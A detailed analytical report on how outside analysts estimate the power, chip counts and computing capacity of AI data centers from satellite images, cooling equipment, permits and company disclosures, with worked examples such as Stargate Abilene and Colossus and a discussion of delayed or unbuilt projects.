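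Money is the main limit on more frequent coverage. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, monthly images of 100 sites would cost $1.2 million a year, which is a lot for a research group but little for a government. Somebody also has to interpret the images. The federation's author, a trained imagery analyst with years of experience, warns that newcomers may find this difficult.

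Still, the longest delays seem to have come from a lack of attention. Amazon's plans for Madison County were public by January 2024, and free images of the cleared land already existed, but Epoch AI's estimate of the site's size came almost two years later. By the time work began at Stargate UAE, Epoch AI was building its database, and its estimate for that site came about six months after the announcement.

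How soon activity is noticed also depends on what observers are looking for. To power Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. The satellite image from 8 September 2025 shows several already in place, and SemiAnalysis wrote about the Mississippi expansion that month. But according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, the first public sign that turbines were operating there without permits came in November, when neighbours complained about the noise. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* later documented them with a drone-mounted thermal camera.

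## How is a site's power turned into a number of chips?

People outside a data center can't count its chips, so analysts estimate the number from electricity. They work out how much power the computers can draw and divide it by the power each chip needs. Multiplying the result by the chip's speed gives the site's total computing power.

Floor space is a much poorer guide to the number of chips than power is. The first two buildings at Stargate Abilene total 980,000 square feet, and each can run up to 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the site's developer, Crusoe (2025). The chips in one building would fill about 700 racks and cover roughly 1% of its floor. Aisles, pipes and electrical equipment take up much of the rest. A building with half as many chips could look the same from above, but it would need much less power and cooling.

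### Estimating power from cooling equipment

The cooling system has to remove heat as fast as the computers produce it, so its capacity limits how much power they can draw for long.

Epoch AI starts by identifying the type of cooling, because each large fan on a cooling tower can account for far more heat than a small fan on an air-cooled chiller. It gathered specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted regressions, which are statistical formulas, to relate a unit's capacity to its number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space, all of which are visible from above. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate formulas, and the one for chillers uses the number of fans.

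Once the analysts have a capacity for each unit, they count the units and apply two more formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because lights and power supplies also heat the building. Cooling capacity is therefore between IT power and facility power, so the overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE.

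For example, one building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these measurements, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. This is close to the capacity implied by a permit document, which states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the towers can remove about 212 MW. With Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW, depending on the cooling overhead.

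The peak PUE in the second formula is usually higher than the PUE that companies advertise, which is an average over a period such as a year. Google's data centers, for example, averaged 1.09 in 2025. Cooling systems use the most power on hot summer days, and a site needs enough power for those days. Air-cooled sites also tend to have a higher peak PUE than sites with evaporative cooling because air cooling is less efficient. Epoch AI's higher default of 1.4 is close to the average of 1.44 that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports for data centers of at least 30 MW.

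Unlike a permit or press release, cooling equipment is good evidence of what a site can support on the date of the image. But it doesn't show whether that capacity is in use. Building 4 at Abilene had about 80% of its chillers in mid-January 2026 but, by Epoch AI's estimate, did not start running until late May. The same chiller can also remove more or less heat depending on its operating conditions, so even an exact count of units leaves a wide margin of error. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, because their cooling is so hard to see from above.

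### Substations, permits and utility statements

Analysts compare the cooling estimate with other records of a site's power. These records often measure something different, and Abilene illustrates most of the ways they can mislead.

A substation's rating is the most power it can deliver from the grid. *Abilene Data Center Development*, by Mortenson, the contractor that built the substations, describes a 200 MW substation begun in 2022 and a 1 GW one begun in 2025. Together they could supply eight buildings with 150 MW each. The larger one could deliver its full capacity by 10 March 2026, but only two buildings were running then, and Epoch AI's figures imply that those two needed less than 300 MW. An analyst who treated the rating as current power use would have overstated that use about fourfold.

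A year or two earlier, the same method would have given far too low a figure for the planned campus. ENR, a construction magazine, reports that the 200 MW substation could not adequately supply the project, so the builders added a gas power plant. Counting transformers can also give a wrong figure, because Mortenson's design for the larger substation includes a spare that stays in service, and three of the five main transformers were temporary units.

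Satellite images do not directly show a substation's rating, but analysts can estimate it from the substation's size. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists estimated that an unlabelled substation could provide about 150 MW because it was roughly the same size as one that the utility had described as 150 MW. The utility had also announced that xAI had requested another 150 MW and that a new substation was being built to supply it, which supported the estimate. This method requires a similar substation nearby with a known rating.

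Utility statements cover the power a customer receives from the grid or has asked for. They are useful because the utility has to plan for that load, but they leave out anything the customer generates itself. In May 2025 the Memphis utility's figure of 150 MW for Colossus left out the 422 MW of gas turbines that campaigners had photographed there weeks earlier. Consumption figures, such as a year's electricity bill, would also make a site look smaller than it is. Epoch AI says AI data centers typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

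Adding up the generators in air permits would have understated Abilene's size. If its 62 diesel generators are 2.5 MW each, like the average one in Virginia, they can supply about 155 MW, roughly enough for one building. The ten gas turbines can generate another 360 MW, according to Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026). The total is 515 MW, less than half of the campus's 1.2 GW.

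The permits also leave it unclear how to count the gas turbines in a power estimate. They allow continuous use, but Crusoe told Floodlight that the turbines would only provide backup. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* also said that building the plant would let the site get power sooner. A turbine can be the main supply at first and a backup once the grid connection is ready, so the right way to count it may change from year to year.

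Analysts also have to find all the relevant permits and check which equipment exists. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* covers five turbines of 34.1 MW each, or about 170 MW. That is less than half of the plant, which also has turbines from another manufacturer, according to Cleanview, an energy analytics firm. A search for "Stargate" would miss the document because it lists the applicant as the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association and the site as the Longhorn Data Center. The developers have also applied to install 41 more turbines. If these are similar in size to the first ten, the total would be about 1.8 GW, well above what the existing eight buildings need.

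### From power to chips

If analysts know how many chips a data center has, they can calculate its IT power:

IT power = chip quantity × server power per chip × IT overhead

Epoch AI trusts this more than the cooling model, but the chip quantity is seldom public. Usually the analysts have to rearrange the formula and start with the power:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

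Chip power is the manufacturer's rating for the chip alone. The server overhead accounts for everything else in the AI servers, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining IT equipment in the data center. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200 chips, the two overheads multiply to 1.74, so a data center with these racks needs 1.74 watts of IT power for every watt of chip power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, it needs 2.44 watts of facility power, which is the figure Epoch AI gives for a whole site.

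Data sheets make it possible to check the 1.74. According to SemiAnalysis, a B200 in this rack is rated at 1,200 watts. Supermicro, which sells the racks, gives a total power of 132 kW for 72 chips, or 1.83 kW each. Dividing this by 1.2 kW gives a server overhead of 1.53, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 1.74. Supermicro also lists an operating range of 125 to 135 kW, which puts the combined factor between 1.65 and 1.78. The server overhead is fairly solid for Nvidia's racks, but the 1.14 is less so because it relies on expert advice and a single reference design.

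Epoch AI also uses 1.74 for other companies' servers, including those with Google's and Amazon's chips. Because the figure comes from a different company's servers, the estimate would be wrong if a Google rack had relatively more or less supporting equipment.

The last step converts chips into H100-equivalents:

H100e = chip quantity × operations per second per chip ÷ 1,979 trillion

The speeds have to be on the same basis. Nvidia's data sheets normally quote a maximum speed with "sparsity", a technique that doubles the figure by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. Most large training runs do not use it, as far as Epoch AI knows. Nvidia lists 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the GB200 rack, so the usable figure is 360,000 trillion, or 5,000 trillion per chip. One B200 therefore equals about 2.53 H100e. Forgetting to halve the rack's figure would double the estimate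 for the whole data center.

### When the chip type is not public

Most owners do not say which chips are in a particular building, so Epoch AI infers the type from who owns the chips and when the building started running. It keeps a separate database of which companies have acquired which chips, and it assumes that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, the TPU v6e and v7. For a Microsoft building running by the second quarter of 2025, it would assume Nvidia B200s.

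The inference is most reliable for companies that mainly use one kind of chip, such as Meta, xAI and Microsoft, which mostly use Nvidia's. But a large company may receive several models in the same quarter and send them to different sites. The database shows which chips the company bought, but not which building got the fastest ones.

The reasoning can also become circular. Epoch AI's figures for the chips xAI owns come from its own study of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon come partly from the same kind of study. Using those totals to estimate which chips are in the same data centers would add no information, so Epoch AI says it uses only the parts of the ownership database that have other sources.

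There are no past sales to look up for buildings that haven't opened yet, so Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimated the future computing capacity of most Stargate sites from their planned power and the rate at which leading chips have been getting more efficient. The exception was Abilene, where Crusoe had disclosed the number of chips.

### One building at Abilene

Abilene's eight buildings share a design, so one of them is enough to show the whole calculation. Epoch AI compared six sources on the campus's power, including direct reports and the results of its cooling and chip models. They gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy value. The rest is arithmetic:

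147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power

105,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) = about 50,000 chips

50,000 chips × 2.53 = about 127,000 H100e

Eight such buildings would have about a million H100e, in line with Epoch AI's current estimate for the campus. For that estimate, Epoch AI uses a slightly lower IT power of 103 MW per building and assumes a mix of B200s and the newer B300s.

The result also matches the companies' published figures once each figure is divided by the number of buildings it covers, as in the table.

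| Published figure | What it appears to measure | MW per building |
|---|---|---|
| Two substations, 1.2 GW for eight buildings | Maximum supply from the grid | 150 |
| Crusoe's total for the campus, 1.2 GW for eight buildings | Facility power | 150 |
| Crusoe's first phase, 206 MW for two buildings | IT power | 103 |
| Oracle's progress report, 618 MW for six buildings | IT power | 103 |
| On-site gas plant, 360 MW for eight buildings | Backup power | 45 |

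Crusoe's report describes both 206 MW and 1.2 GW as capacity. If both were facility power, the last six buildings would need about 166 MW each, compared with 103 MW for each of the first two. Oracle's figures make this unlikely. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes the company as saying in September 2026 that six buildings represented 618 MW and 75% of the total, or 103 MW for every building. The simplest explanation is that 206 MW and 618 MW refer to IT power and 1.2 GW to facility power for the whole site. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI made the same judgement about an earlier Oracle post, reading "200 megawatts" as roughly 300 MW of facility power.

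The two 150 MW figures are probably not independent. Crusoe's total equals the campus's 1.2 GW grid connection, so the company may have been quoting the size of that connection.

### How much of the answer was already public

The estimate of 50,000 chips matches Crusoe's own figure, but the match is only limited evidence that the method works. Crusoe had published its figure before Epoch AI opened its database, and some of the six power estimates came from the chip model, which takes a chip count as an input. Working back from 147 MW to 50,000 chips therefore partly recovers a number that went into the calculation.

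A later revision also suggests that Epoch AI didn't derive the chip count from its power estimate. It lowered its estimate of IT power for the first four buildings from 421 MW to 412 MW but left computing capacity at 509,000 H100e. A chip count based on the power estimate should have fallen by about 2% as well.

The power estimate helped interpret the number Crusoe disclosed, which was ambiguous. Crusoe wrote that each building could operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Taken literally, that means 50,000 racks, which would hold 3.6 million chips and use 6.6 GW. It could also mean 50,000 GB200 modules, each with two B200 chips. Those 100,000 chips would need about 209 MW of IT power, more than the highest of the six estimates for the whole building. Only 50,000 individual chips fit the available power, and Epoch AI has found that this is what the industry usually means by such phrases.

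Figures given as "up to" a certain number can also change. Expansion Solutions' *Crusoe to build data center outside Abilene, Texas* reported that each building would be able to run as many as 100,000 GPUs, but Crusoe's later figure is half that. An analyst who used the first figure without checking it against the power supply could have overstated the site's computing capacity by a factor of two.

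Oracle's reports to investors are a better test because they cover chips delivered, not just the design. Abilene had received more than 96,000 GB200 GPUs by Oracle's results call in December 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure*. Epoch AI thinks the second building became fully operational at about that time, so the total comes to about 48,000 chips per building.

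The reports also allow a rough check on the power each chip needs. In June 2026, Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call* (2026) put deliveries at 42% of Abilene's capacity. By September the figure was 75%, and Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs there in its latest quarter. The 33-point increase is about 270 MW, or 2.1 kW per chip, which is close to the 2.09 kW (1.2 × 1.74) given by Epoch AI's formula.

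Such close agreement is partly luck, since the two periods do not match exactly and Oracle rounded its percentages. Oracle's megawatt figures are also probably planned power rather than measured power. Still, Oracle reported its chip and power deliveries separately, and they fit the formula well.

The most independent evidence is physical. Analysts can count the chillers in satellite images, and Mortenson has described the substations it built. This evidence supports the power estimate but would not show whether the racks contain B200s.

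### Which assumption matters most

The next table repeats the calculation for one building, changing one thing at a time. The older chip is Nvidia's H100, rated at 700 watts, and the overhead factor for it stays at 1.74.

| Assumption | IT power (MW) | Chips | H100e | Change in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 105 | 50,000 | 127,000 | – |
| Peak PUE of 1.2 | 122 | 59,000 | 148,000 | +17% |
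| Facility power of 190 MW, the highest of the six estimates | 136 | 65,000 | 164,000 | +29% |
| 147 MW mistaken for IT power | 147 | 70,000 | 178,000 | +40% |
| H100 chips | 105 | 86,000 | 86,000 | −32% |

Chip type makes the biggest difference. With H100s the building would hold over 70% more chips but do about a third less computing, so the original estimate would be nearly 1.5 times the true figure. The real gap would probably be larger, because H100 servers are usually air-cooled and use extra power for fans. Amazon's chips would have a similar effect. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing to power, 105 MW would support only about 83,000 H100e.

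Changing the peak PUE matters about half as much. A value of 1.2 is probably too low for Abilene. Crusoe designs its data centers for an average PUE of 1.2 to 1.3, but the peak is higher than the average, and the campus uses air-cooled chillers in a hot part of Texas. Oracle's figure of 103 MW per building also fits a peak PUE of about 1.4 much better than 1.2, if the 147 MW figure is right.

Confusing facility power with IT power causes a larger error in the chip estimate than using a slightly wrong PUE, but a careful analyst can often catch the mistake by comparing several figures, as at Abilene.

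Nobody would publish those figures for an undeclared cluster. If a state's analysts knew only that a hidden site had 147 MW of facility power, they could estimate its capacity at anywhere from 86,000 to 148,000 H100e, depending on which of the two peak PUE values and which of the two Nvidia chips they assumed. A better count of the chillers would not narrow this range much. Knowing which chips the host state had been able to buy or make would help more, but that information would have to come from sales records, customs data or intelligence.

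## How accurate have power and chip estimates been?

Published checks suggest that outside analysts can usually estimate the power of a large, well-documented data center to within about 40%. However, most of the checks come from the analysts themselves, and many compare one estimate with another. Chip estimates are less certain because they include the error in the power estimates as well as errors of their own.

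### How well the cooling model fits

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity of a site in two cases, and its model matched both almost exactly. In other cases, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips.

These results probably overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was originally higher, and Epoch AI then tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. This tuning was sensible, but a model usually fits the sites used to tune it better than new ones, so estimates for new sites are likely to range more widely than 77–118%.

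The usual solution is to fit a model to some sites and test it on others. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) does this for a simpler model, which predicts power capacity from floor area and climate. In one illustrative run, the researchers trained it on 85% of the data centers with known capacities and tested it on the other 15%. A similar test of the cooling model would need many more sites with known cooling capacities than the two Epoch AI had.

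Manufacturers' specifications suggest a much wider margin of error. Depending on operating conditions, the same equipment might remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts. The Federation of American Scientists points out that analysts can count cooling towers but cannot tell how fast the fans are turning. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

Epoch AI judges that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true figure should be between 71 and 140 MW four times out of five. The remaining fifth, or about 19 sites in a database of 96, would be off by more than any of the comparisons in the 77–118% range. Many of the estimates also use permits and company statements, so the factor of 1.4 does not measure the accuracy of satellite images alone.

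### The match at Omaha

The best documented close match is the Google building in Omaha, where the model's estimate of 210.5 MW for seven cooling towers was within 1% of the figure implied by a permit. However, the permit gives only the water flow, and converting it to megawatts assumes the towers cool the water by 10°F (about 5.6°C). If they cooled it by only 5°F, they would remove half as much heat. The permit is therefore good evidence that the model estimates the towers' nominal size correctly, but weaker evidence of how much heat they remove in use.

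It is weaker still as a check on IT power. That much cooling could support at least 175 MW of IT equipment, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each of the three operating buildings. Spare towers or a smaller temperature drop might explain part of the gap. If 79 MW is right, an analyst relying on the cooling equipment alone would have estimated more than twice the building's actual IT power.

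### The mistake at Fairwater

The main known failure of the cooling model came from confusing two types of equipment. Epoch AI applied its formula for cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Both types have fans on top, but a cooling tower evaporates water and can remove far more heat per fan.

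The building's size revealed the error. A similar mistake at a site with fewer fans might have produced a believable number, and nobody would have published the correct type of cooling for a secret site. The formula's error margin is useful only if the analysts have chosen the right formula.

### Comparisons at the Colossus sites

The Federation of American Scientists compared Epoch AI's estimates for the first Colossus site in Memphis with a published capacity of 300 MW. The estimates, based on the cooling equipment, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and the federation considered them consistent with the published figure. This is a weak test because the range is so wide. The 300 MW was also the total xAI had requested from the utility, and the site may be able to use more. Epoch AI now estimates 340 MW of IT power there. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site would need 476 MW, which is also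 within the range.

The federation made a more precise estimate of 150 MW for one of the substations, based on its similarity to a neighbouring one. But the utility had announced the same figure before the federation published its study, so the match shows only that the inference was reasonable.

Colossus 2 better shows what these estimates can do. In January 2026 Elon Musk said the site had reached 1 GW, but Epoch AI's satellite analysis found only 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Even if the chillers could remove twice as much heat as Epoch estimated, they would support only about 700 MW. The estimate was too rough to establish the site's exact capacity, but it cast serious doubt on Musk's claim.

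Later that year, a securities filing by SpaceX, whose AI business owns the site, described an expansion with at least 220,000 more GB300 processors and over 400 MW more computing power. From this, Epoch AI estimated that the site had at least 830 MW of server power in June 2026. Epoch AI then added its usual 14% for other IT equipment to get 946 MW of IT power, the figure in its current record. Estimates based on the cooling equipment (about 850 MW) and the gas turbines (about 900 MW) were 10% and 5% lower than that figure.

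The agreement is close, but Epoch AI had the filing when it made the comparison, so the test was not blind. The filing also described a "next phase of expansion", and Epoch AI used the physical evidence to judge whether SpaceX had completed it. Companies have legal reasons to be more careful in a securities filing than on social media, but SpaceX warns on the cover of its *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

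Cleanview estimated in mid-May that the site had about 59 turbines totaling 1.3 GW and no utility power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, 946 MW of IT power would require about 1.32 GW. Unless SpaceX added more turbines over the next month, the site would have had no spare capacity at full load. The true IT power may therefore have been somewhat lower than 946 MW.

Forecasts add another source of error. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026. By August 2026 it put the figure at 1.112 million, 21% less, and projected 1.824 million for early 2027. Epoch AI also expected Stargate Abilene to reach 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, but Oracle's figures in September implied less than 900 MW. The forecasts were too optimistic about construction schedules at both sites, which is a separate problem from measuring equipment already in place.

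### Why the chip count is less certain

Even a correct power figure can lead to a wrong chip count. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 air-cooled chillers on site by 22 August 2025. It estimated that they provided about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI reached the same chip count, but relied partly on Musk's posts, according to an Epoch note quoted by 404 Media.

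Epoch AI's standard formula, which uses 2.09 kW per chip, would give a lower number, about 96,000 chips for 200 MW of IT power. SemiAnalysis's figure works if the 200 MW only has to cover the server racks, which use about 1.83 kW per chip, and not other IT equipment. The minimum figures in the SpaceX filing also come to about 1.8 kW per chip. What analysts include in the power figure thus changes the chip count by about 15%, even when they agree on the number of chillers.

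The type of chip can matter much more. For example, Epoch AI gives all five existing and planned buildings at Google's Omaha site the same IT power but assumes newer chips in the later ones.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apr 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | Nov 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | Jun 2026 | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | Jan 2028, projected | 79 | 304,000 |
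| 5 | Jul 2028, projected | 79 | 401,000 |

Building 3 is estimated to have almost three times the computing capacity of Building 1 with the same power. If Google replaced the chips in Building 1 with the newer ones in Building 3, Building 1's capacity could almost triple with little change visible from outside. An estimate based on Building 1's opening date would then be far too low.

Analysts also have to judge whether the racks are installed and running. At Meta's Eagle Mountain data center, a satellite image showed coloured streaks on many cooling fans and cars parked at the entrances. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats these as strong evidence that two buildings were operating. The satellite records different colours at slightly different times, so moving fan blades appear as coloured streaks. This evidence helps distinguish a working building from an idle one, but it doesn't show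 whether the building is half full or full.

The user can be even harder to identify. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, but when Epoch AI compared images from February and June, it saw "no major changes" apart from some solar panels nearby.

When several companies occupy a building, analysts may not be able to work out one tenant's share from the cooling equipment. Globaia's *Datacenter Buildout*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s for xAI in a shared building in Atlanta. These numbers come from documents that Business Insider found in the files of Develop Fulton, a local development authority, and analysts could not have obtained them from satellite images.

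### How the errors combine

Suppose analysts estimate that a data center has 100 MW of IT power and assume it is full of B200s. The next table adds one source of uncertainty at a time, starting with Epoch AI's factor of 1.4. The chips may be H100s instead, the halls may be only 70% full, and the company of interest may use only half of the installed chips. The figures of 70% and half are illustrative.

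| What is uncertain | Number of chips | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,000 | 121,000 |
| IT power | 34,000–67,000 | 86,000–169,000 |
| IT power and chip type | 34,000–115,000 | 59,000–169,000 |
| The above and how full the halls are | 24,000–115,000 | 41,000–169,000 |
| The above and the company's share | 12,000–115,000 | 21,000–169,000 |

The number of chips varies more than the computing capacity because H100s are slower but use less power, so more of them fit within the same power limit. The last row matters for estimating how much computing a particular company has, but not for an agreement that limits the total at each site.

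The ranges in the table combine the worst cases for every error, which are unlikely to occur together if the errors are independent. Treating the ranges for power, chip type and fullness as 80% intervals and combining them on a logarithmic scale gives about 54,000 to 128,000 H100e for the site. The analysts could be confident that it was a large cluster but could not tell whether it exceeded a limit of 100,000 H100e.

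### Were the sceptics right?

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought the number and type of chips and the amount of power in use would be hard to determine. The federation replied that images are still valuable for checking visible construction and roughly estimating capacity.

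Later work has only partly answered Heim and Pilz's objection about power. If analysts can see and correctly identify a large site's cooling equipment, they can now make useful estimates of how much power the site could use. But the objection was about how much power the site is using, and moving fans and parked cars indicate that only roughly.

Thermal images might improve power estimates. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image of a Bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, taken by the company SatVu at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which shows where heat is escaping and how much. SatVu did not name the facility, but Riot Platforms has a mine in the town that uses 700 MW. SatVu launched a second thermal satellite in March 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends more research on using such images to study data centers.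 Analysts would need to test the method on sites with known power consumption before they could use it to estimate power reliably.

Heim and Pilz's point about chip numbers also still partly holds, since analysts usually have to infer them from power or find them in company documents. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images taken during construction might show how many rows of racks a building will hold, but it does not use this method to estimate chip numbers. Heim and Pilz still appear to be right about chip type. Epoch AI's progress on chip type has come from sales data and disclosures, and the federation recommends satellite images for verifying construction "rather than for measuring compute or internal activities".

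The US government may soon collect data that would allow a much better test of the power estimates. On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration, its energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centers of at least 1 MW, which is open for public comment until 26 January 2027. About 1,400 respondents would report the power use of individual facilities, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). If the agency publishes figures for individual sites, researchers could compare them with estimates analysts made before the figures were released.

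## How do announced but unbuilt projects distort the count?

Many headline totals for data centers consist mostly of unbuilt projects. Companies announce campuses years before the first chips arrive, and some never finish them. Adding up announcements therefore gives a much larger figure than counting working data centers.

### From announcement to operation

A project passes through roughly seven stages, and outsiders need different evidence for each.

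| Stage | Evidence | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Press release or request for a grid connection | Land, money, permits, a customer |
| Permitted | Approved building and air permits | Any work on the site |
| Ground cleared | Bare earth in satellite images | Buildings |
| Built | Finished roofs, then chillers and generators | A power supply |
| Connected to power | Completed substation, utility statement or gas turbines | Chips |
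| Filled with chips | Delivery figures or securities filings | Working software, users |
| In use | Heat, moving fans or metered consumption | Knowledge of what the chips are doing |

The order of a project's stages can vary. At Colossus 1, for example, xAI started its first chips before it had an air permit or a new substation. The date of an announcement can also be unclear. Microsoft (2026) says it announced the first facility at Fairwater, its Wisconsin data center, in May 2024. But Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* (2026) records a public meeting about the campus in June 2023 and steel going up by February 2024. The last stages can be months apart. Microsoft switched on equipment at Fairwater in April 2026 and declared the facility fully operational in June.

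Headline totals usually count projects as soon as they are announced. Sightline Climate, a data firm, tracked 777 large data centers announced worldwide since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW, according to the website TMIA. Epoch AI includes a project only after construction starts, and only if it has a significant chance of completion.

Unit errors are also easy to miss in totals this large. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) covered Sightline's findings, and Axios also published a chart of 529 announced projects. If each project exceeds 50 MW, Sightline's minimum, they total more than 26 GW. A total in the tens or hundreds must therefore be in gigawatts, even if it is labeled in megawatts.

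Few unbuilt projects end in a formal cancellation. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that, of the giant projects proposed between 2021 and 2024, only 12% had early phases running, 3% had been cancelled, and another 48% were uncertain, delayed or stalled. The institute expects about half of the projects to shrink or never open, so a list that removes only cancelled projects will still include a lot of capacity that nobody will build.

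### Checking the announcements at Ajman

Satellite images can be used to check a developer's account of construction. Khazna, a data center company, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW facility in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this. In it, the Federation of American Scientists could make out the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground, which a sharper image later showed to be the start of a road.

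On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and they were still working on the base of the building in late May. The metal supports seem to have neared completion only in August. If "steel structures" meant the building's frame, the claim was at least four months early, but Khazna may have meant something else.

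The company had originally said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after the announcement. The April statement said the "initial project phase" would be finished in December 2026. That is 26 months after the announcement, within the 18 to 30 months that the federation considers normal. The new date was therefore much more realistic, although the statement exaggerated the progress to date.

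An analyst who believed the first schedule would have credited the Emirates with 100 MW of computing capacity more than a year too early. Analysts could use the images to correct this error because Khazna had made the site's location public.

### How many projects are late?

In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that nearly 40% of American data center projects due that year were at risk of running more than three months late. The estimate used data from SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite. *Analytics group signals possible delays*, in Tom's Hardware, describes the method as looking for milestones such as land clearing and foundations, then comparing them with public statements, permits and interviews. *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*, in PYMNTS, adds that SynMax used benchmarks from IIR Energy, an industry research group. Neither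 article gives the number of projects in the sample, so it is hard to tell how much a few sites could have changed the percentage.

SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes its analysis as purely observational, without permit reviews or interviews, though the newspaper may have done those checks itself. SynMax records when land clearing and the first structure appear, then uses the history of earlier projects to estimate a completion date. At one site due on 30 June 2026, clearing had begun only in March 2026, and SynMax's median estimate was December 2027. Another building was going up so quickly that SynMax expected it to be finished in May 2027, more than seven months early.

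These are forecasts, and SynMax sells the data behind them. The evidence of delay is strong for a bare plot due to open in three months. It is weaker for a half-built site, because developers build at very different speeds. A model based on typical projects would probably have predicted that Colossus 1 would take far longer to build than it did.

The number of delays also depends on what the developer promised. Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* reports that Vantage, the developer of a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, had promised only the first building for the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that the whole campus was due then. In early April builders had cleared six plots and started work on one, which would put the campus far behind schedule if all ten buildings were due in 2026. If only the first was due, and the buildings are equal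 in size, the capacity at risk that year was 140 MW, a tenth of the campus's total. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, though 2027 was more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle, which are to use and equip the campus, both said work was on schedule.

Sightline forecast that 30–50% of the large data centers due worldwide in 2026 would be late. Of at least 16 GW due that year, only 5 GW was under construction, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. The other 11 GW had no visible construction, although typical projects take 12 to 18 months to build. Some later headlines misreported the forecast as half of American data centers being delayed or cancelled, although Sightline had found only nine cancelled projects in its whole database.

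*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, argues that this gets the state of the industry wrong. It says that Sightline's list is weighted towards well-publicised projects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be delayed, and that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. Some of that capacity may be due after 2026, in which case it is not directly comparable with Sightline's count. Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* puts capacity under construction worldwide at over 23 GW in September 2025, but this figure is hard to compare for the same reason, since it apparently includes capacity regardless of when it is due.

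SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, and its evidence that its forecasts have barely changed in six months does not show that they are right. Its criticism of the denominator is still persuasive, because a percentage of announced projects is a poor measure of the whole industry if the list contains many weak projects and misses many solid ones. Knuhtsen and colleagues start taking a project seriously when it has at least two of three things: land, a definite source of power, and approved permits.

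### Stopping and starting at Fairwater

A project may still be built after construction visibly stops. Microsoft paused early work on Fairwater's second phase in January 2025 while it reviewed the scope and "recent changes in technology", according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*. WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again* reports that the company restarted preliminary work and then stopped again. Foundation and steel work was scheduled to begin in November 2025 and was under way by March 2026, with completion planned for early 2028.

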